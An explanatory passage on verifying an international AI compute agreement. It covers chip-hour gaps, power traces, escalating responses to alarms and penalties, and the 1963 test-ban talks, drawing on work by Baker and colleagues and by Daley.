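Power traces can help a verifier detect when an operator has secretly become more efficient than the chip-hour account assumes. Baker and colleagues suggest that a new training method may also change the pattern of power draw, which would alert the verifier. They leave open whether an operator could finish a job in fewer chip-hours without changing its usual power pattern.

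### After an alarm

Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA often responds to ambiguous findings by re-establishing a plant's inventory, although this is slow and expensive. There is no inventory of past computation to re-establish, so a verifier can reduce U only by confirming more declared work or by finding evidence for a lower total.

The chip-hour estimate in the first table leaves a gap of 1.1 × 10²⁶. If intact seals prove that 20 million of those chip-hours were idle, the total falls by 3.6 × 10²⁵ and the gap shrinks to 7.3 × 10²⁵. More reruns can help only if the operator has kept the data. If it deletes customers' prompts after a few days to protect their privacy, a quarterly alarm will come too late for anyone to check most of the work done on those prompts.

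Baker and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe responses:

1. The verifier asks for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides.
2. It investigates the suspicious site more intensively, for example by rerunning a larger sample of jobs or interviewing more staff.
3. It uses more intrusive methods. A test that normally reports only whether the operator complied could release more detail, and in the end inspectors might read the operator's code.
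4. In an emergency, it demands that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation.
5. The states that enforce the agreement impose part of a penalty, or impose the full penalty with some probability.

A pause at the example site would cost $4.8 million a day at $2 per chip-hour. It would stop a run still under way but wouldn't recover a model the operator had already copied elsewhere.

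The partial penalty is meant for a state that commits many small violations, each too ambiguous to prove. If each of ten ambiguous findings brings a tenth of the full penalty, spreading out the violation no longer reduces the total penalty. But an honest operator with slow software also has a large U, quarter after quarter. Unless the verifier has first tried to explain the gap, partial penalties would punish operators for being inefficient.

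Refusing to cooperate also needs a consequence, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal as a violation in itself. Under the draft treaty, an executive council approves challenge inspections. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and both must agree to its proactive decisions. If that requirement covers inspections, either state could block an inspection of its own sites.

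Daley recommends that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it, such as more inspections or suspended market access. Otherwise they will have to negotiate what an alarm means while one of them is under suspicion.

### How much uncertainty to accept

The parties can use statistics to calculate how many false alarms to expect if they accept a 5% chance of missing a violation, but not to decide whether 5% is acceptable. Daley illustrates this with the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, rather than a technical calculation. The talks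 also stalled over other matters, including inspection procedures, and the treaty that the parties signed later that year didn't cover underground tests.

Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley describes how opponents of a test ban argued from real technical doubts. For example, a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents stressed the conditions in which this would work best, while supporters of the ban stressed its difficulty and the consequences of getting caught.

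Opponents and supporters of a compute agreement could both cite the same study, because its value for β depends on the assumptions used. Opponents could cite 1.16 to argue that the example site might hide nine forbidden runs, while supporters could cite 0.059 to argue that it couldn't hide even one.

Asking for more access may not settle the argument. A state that fears spying will restrict what inspectors can see, which leaves more uncertainty. Domestic critics can then demand stricter verification, which requires more access and increases the fear of spying. Daley thinks better analytical tools could worsen this cycle, because software that finds hidden training runs can also extract secrets from the monitoring data.

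Daley proposes that the parties test the methods together before their negotiating positions harden, using agreed attack scenarios and publishing the uncertainty in the results. For compute, they could start by measuring how much the chip-hour and energy estimates differ at a real site. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley doubts that AI negotiators can wait that long and recommends short rounds of testing that governments, companies and independent scientists could begin unofficially.
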